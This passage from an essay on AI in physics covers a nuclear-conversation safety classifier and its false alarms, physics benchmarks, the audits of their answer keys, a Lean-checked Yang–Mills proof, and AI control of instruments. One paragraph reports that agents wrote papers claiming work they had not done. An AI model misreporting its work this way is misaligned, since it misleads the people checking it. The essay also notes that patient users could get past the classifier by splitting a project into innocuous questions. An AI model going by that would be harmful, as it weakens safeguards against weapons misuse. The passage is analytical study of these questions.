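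Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations passed as benign.

These numbers also reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of harmful prompts, and the only errors were missed ones, then

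1 − 0.052h = 0.962,

so h is about 0.73. Roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a reasonable chance, about one in eleven, of getting through 80 of them without a mistake.

In real use, a much smaller share of conversations is harmful, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear physics wants a bomb. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Both rates are invented, but the classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic began running it on some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle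 East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from some Anthropic staff who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is encouraging evidence that it can catch people who ask openly, but weaker evidence that it can catch patient people, who might split a project into questions about explosives, metals and neutrons that each belong in an ordinary physics course. Dobson and Selden's reading list would have looked much like a list of such questions.

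Telling a student from a bomb-maker requires knowing about people, including what they are likely to want, and about recent news. A physics-only system lacks this knowledge, and in Drexler's scheme it would not even see the customer's own words. Any screening would have to happen earlier, either in the component that talks to customers or in an office where people read every order and understand enough physics to see what it is for.

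## AI systems at work in physics, and how their results are checked

People who screen orders for a physics system need to know how directly it can act on its answers. A program that returns a number affects the world only through the person who reads it, while a program that steers a machine can have effects before anyone reads its output. Physicists already use AI to calculate, simulate, design experiments and run instruments, and each of these uses lets the system affect the world more directly than the one before.

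### From calculating to running a machine

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent test of calculation, tested AI agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Most of the problems called for a formula or a number, but one required a simulation of a fluid flowing over a flat plate, to find the width of the first disturbances to develop just above the surface. The expected method was to write a program that solves the equations of fluid motion in three dimensions, run it and measure the result. Astra got the right answer on a rented machine with two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. Physics foundation models such as Walrus also simulate fluids, but they often fail under unfamiliar conditions.

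In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a program that designs detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. The program adjusts a simulated arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts to make the detector as sensitive as possible. In simulations, some of its designs could survey up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human design could.

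AI has been used to control physics instruments. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, bounces lasers between hanging mirrors, and a control system constantly nudges the mirrors to keep them aligned. These nudges shake the mirrors slightly and can hide a signal. In 2025 a team from Google DeepMind and LIGO reported that a neural network trained in simulation had controlled mirrors at the Louisiana site. It reduced the noise from the control system more than thirtyfold at frequencies between 10 and 30 hertz. In 2022 DeepMind had used a neural network to control a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that confines hot gas with magnets. The network set the voltages on 19 magnetic coils and held the gas in shapes that physicists had chosen.

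| Work | Example | What it affects directly | What can show it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Astra's answers to research problems | Text on a screen | Another calculation |
| Simulating | The flow over a plate | Text on a screen | A finer simulation, or a real plate in a wind tunnel |
| Designing experiments | Gravitational-wave detectors | A plan that people may carry out | Building the detector |
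| Running instruments | LIGO's mirrors | The mirrors | The instrument's own readings |

### Fifty problems from physicists' notes

TheoPhysEval began in the spring of 2026, when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. Models are trained on so much of the internet that they may simply reproduce a published answer. The model got the problem wrong but came close, and it finished after a few hints, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Raju and his colleagues then asked physicists around the world for similar problems.

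Each problem had to be related to current research and have a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors found one in their notes. More often they changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers. Raju called this "a small research project just for us" in a blog post quoted in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). For example, Raju had co-written a paper with a calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, and the benchmark problem is the equivalent calculation in four dimensions. Adapting it took him about a day. Two of the weaker agents found the right formulas but did not change the number of dimensions.

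Each agent attempted every problem once with web access and once without. With the web, Astra solved 49 problems at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the two open-weight models 27 and 21. Without the web, Astra and Opus each solved 46, although many problems depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The scores are somewhat uncertain because each agent had only one attempt per problem under each condition. An agent that solved 90 per cent of such problems on average would score 49 or better about one time in thirty.

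At first Astra's score seemed to be just under 90 per cent. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and found subtle errors in several of them. After they corrected these, their answers all agreed with Astra's. One of the faulty solutions was by Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who told Kagan-Kans that he now uses Astra to check about one of his old papers a day for errors.

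This is good evidence that Astra calculates at least as reliably as the specialists. But the experts rechecked these solutions because Astra disagreed with them, so if an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answer would still count as correct. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

None of the agents solved the remaining problem, which is to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The solution involves a play on the words of the question, so the failure may not mean much. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers face similar ones when they have slightly imprecise data and must find the physics behind it. Most of the benchmark instead requires calculating a number from a known theory.

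### Wrong answers that were right

Older physics tests had suggested that AI was much worse at the subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 per cent on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the results of a review by physicists, mostly at Yale, of the answers marked wrong on six such tests.

On four of the tests, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions where all of Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. Only 12 were real physics errors, the figure reported in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Including the other two tests, which the physicists audited differently, the total is 19 errors in 308 cases.

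Some of the grading mistakes were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P with a fourth resting on top. Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the official answer of (√6/18)P, but the grading program gave no credit because the expressions looked different. Other questions had no single right answer. One asked for the lowest energy of a group of interacting spins without stating which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

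After the corrections, Sol scored 87.5 per cent on the CritPt problems the physicists kept. The two CritPt scores are not strictly comparable, because the physicists audited only 56 of the 70 problems and dropped two of those. They also looked at the model's responses during the review, which may have swayed some of their judgements. On those four tests, nobody reviewed the answers marked right, so the figure of 12 in 250 isn't an error rate for physics in general.

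The real errors that remained often came from using a correct principle where it doesn't apply. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight and the fragments land in different places. All four of Sol's attempts used the rule that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path. But that rule describes the fragments' positions at a single moment, and these fragments could land at different times. A program that checked only the algebra would not have detected this error.

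Both studies show how much physicists rely on an answer key, and how often the key is wrong. In research there isn't one.

### When there is no answer key

Agents do much worse on unsolved problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because a proposed solution would be fairly easy to check. Astra did best, with an average success rate of 14 per cent. Ansari and colleagues took the kind of agent system that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics and tried it on several in theoretical physics. The agents made considerably less progress and fully solved none of them.

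*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test closer to everyday research. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, with a list of conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The subjects included plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Most of them (114) failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

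AI agents can also be wrong when they report errors in published work. In November 2026 a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that the AI was itself wrong in many of these cases. The first item on the list was a paper's claim that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who reviewed a few of the reported errors, thought that "match" was perhaps generous but that the paper had evidence for it. The AI's correction gave too much weight to one way of calibrating the observations, which astronomers generally avoid because they know it is uncertain.

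Astra was right about Karch's solution and Opus was wrong about the galaxies, and the difference probably has as much to do with the questions as with the models. Karch could redo his calculation and see that it came out differently. Whether a simulation agrees well enough with observations depends on how far each instrument can be trusted and what the simulation was for. Astronomers learn to judge this by working with real data, and they never write down some of what they learn.

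### What a proof checker settles

A program such as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A mathematician claims no more than that, because a theorem includes its assumptions. A physicist usually also claims that the assumptions hold for real electrons or real stars, which the derivation cannot show. If an experiment contradicts the conclusion, at least one assumption must be false, provided the derivation and measurement are sound. If the experiment agrees, it supports the assumptions, but other assumptions might have led to the same result.

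Physicists also accept ideas that a proof checker would reject. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, gives the example of Robert Laughlin's Nobel Prize-winning 1983 explanation of how electrons in a thin layer behave in a strong magnetic field. A direct calculation would have involved far too many electrons for any computer, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their quantum state from its symmetry and from how it had to behave in extreme cases. Lean could not have verified the guess, because Laughlin had not derived it from anything. Physicists came to trust it because it agreed with calculations for small numbers of electrons and later experiments found the fractional electric charges it predicted.

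Quantum Yang–Mills theory involves both kinds of checking. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954. Physicists built their account of the strong nuclear force on it, and by 2008 they had used that account to calculate the proton's mass to within a few per cent. But nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof, checked in Lean, that they do. The proof covers the "pure" theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but not the quarks they act on. It solves half of a famous prize problem; the other half is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

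OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee kept the material private at first while it checked the proof, and released the last of it on 25 November. As with the Riemann hypothesis, Lean had already checked the logic, so the members concentrated on whether the definitions in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, and had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues report that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

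A valid theorem can prove less than its announcement claims, as a simpler example shows. A theory of particles that never affect one another meets the general requirements for a quantum theory. A theorem that established only the existence of "a theory that meets these requirements" could therefore be true without describing nuclear forces. Lean would accept it, and only someone who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory would object.

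The proof is a result in mathematics, so a system limited to mathematics could in principle have found it, but that system would have had no information connecting the theorem to atomic nuclei. The proof added little to the evidence that the theory describes nature, which came from particle accelerators and large computer calculations. If the theory had turned out to be inconsistent, physicists would have had to treat it as an approximation to something else, but the measurements it had explained would not have changed.

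### Theories that no experiment can yet decide

Physicists have no proof to check and no experiment to run in quantum gravity, the attempt to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Huxiu explains that the problem is not clearly defined, and observing quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond present technology.

Those effects should become strong at the Planck energy, about 10^19 times the energy in a proton's mass. The most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, reaches about a million-billionth of that. A ring's maximum energy grows with its size, so a collider with the same magnets would have to be about 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck energy. At the energies of existing machines, many theories predict corrections proportional to the square of the ratio between the machine's energy and the Planck energy, or about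 one part in 10^30. An experiment accurate to one part in ten billion would have to be 10^20 times more accurate to detect them. Rival theories therefore predict the same results for nearly every feasible experiment, so those results can't change the odds between them.

AI could make this situation worse by producing plausible theories faster than people can judge them. In late November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper presenting a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. He developed several of its calculations and proofs with Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that physicists quickly disagreed about whether the theory works.

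Physicists can still check much of a theory of quantum gravity on paper. It should reproduce Einstein's equations for planets and ordinary quantum mechanics for atoms, and it must not contradict itself. These requirements are hard to meet, and an AI that calculates as well as Astra could quickly eliminate theories that fail them. But if several theories passed, even perfect calculation could not show which one was true.

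### Why physics leads to instruments

A mathematics-only system can do most of its work in isolation, because the proof checker can run alongside it. It can try a million proofs, discard those that fail and learn from the rest, without any new information from outside. This may partly explain why agents have made faster progress on open problems in mathematics than in physics. A physics-only system can check its algebra in the same way, but it needs measurements to check its assumptions about the world.

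People could supply an AI system with recorded measurements, which would often be enough. Astronomers had noticed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit more than 50 years before Einstein explained it, and modern telescopes and accelerators have recorded far more data than anyone has fully analysed. A system that worked only from archives could not act on the world, although the archives would still contain information about the Earth and its instruments.

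However, archives contain only the measurements that somebody thought to make. When two theories agree on all of them, progress requires a new experiment for which the theories predict different results. The system could propose one and leave people to build it, as with Krenn's detectors. People would then decide whether to carry out the plan, but they have to understand what they are approving. Krenn and his colleagues published their designs before they had worked out why some performed so well. They could trust the simulated sensitivity because it came from well-known laws of optics, but the simulation would not reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to include.

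Human approval also takes time. If a person has to set up every measurement, a system that could analyse the result in a second may wait a week for it. A laboratory that lets the system adjust the equipment itself will learn faster than one that doesn't, so competing laboratories will have a reason to do the same. With some instruments, it is impossible for a person to approve every adjustment. For example, a fusion plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve each change in the magnets' voltages.

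Direct control of an instrument need not be dangerous. LIGO's network can move some mirrors by tiny amounts, and engineers can limit the forces it applies. The risk depends on what the equipment can do and how many kinds of experiment the system is allowed to choose. A chemistry robot with access to many chemicals has far more ways to cause harm than a mirror controller.

Instrument data also reintroduces local facts that a developer may have worked hard to remove. The laws of gravity contain no such facts, but a detector sensitive enough to test those laws picks up activity around it. The ground under LIGO shakes with ocean waves, passing trains and workday traffic, and the observatory's sensors record all of it. An AI system given those records to remove the noise could learn when people nearby go to work.

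### What the success of general models leaves open

Astra is a general model trained on human text, so its 49 correct answers don't show that a physics-only system could be extremely useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as a system that can also fill in tax forms, hunt for apartments and test software. Nobody knows how much of its ability in physics it would keep without the rest of its knowledge.

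Even the questions in TheoPhysEval require a good deal of knowledge about people. The problem about black holes is so terse that a reader has to know what specialists would take for granted. To solve it, an agent is expected to find the relevant paper, work out which parts apply and write a program in a language that people designed. Turning off web access did not test how far Astra depends on such knowledge, because Astra had already learned it in training. As with the stent, a fair test would need a model trained only on physics and every question restated in equations.

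The programs that designed detectors and steadied LIGO's mirrors are closer to physics-only systems. Neither needed a model of people, and each outperformed the best human work on its task. But people had reduced those tasks to a single measure of success before the programs began, as they do when they specify a heat sink. Chandra and colleagues note that such well-defined calculations come late in research, after somebody has built a theory and decided what to calculate with it. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and the new problems they suggest tend to focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. If general models still lack this judgement after being trained on most of what physicists have written, a system trained on none of it might have even more difficulty developing such judgement.

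A developer could try to provide the judgement by training the system on physics papers. These record which questions physicists found important, which shortcuts they trusted and how they argued with critics. The system would also learn about physicists themselves, because the papers are written in human language by named people who thank their colleagues, cite their rivals and try to persuade reviewers.
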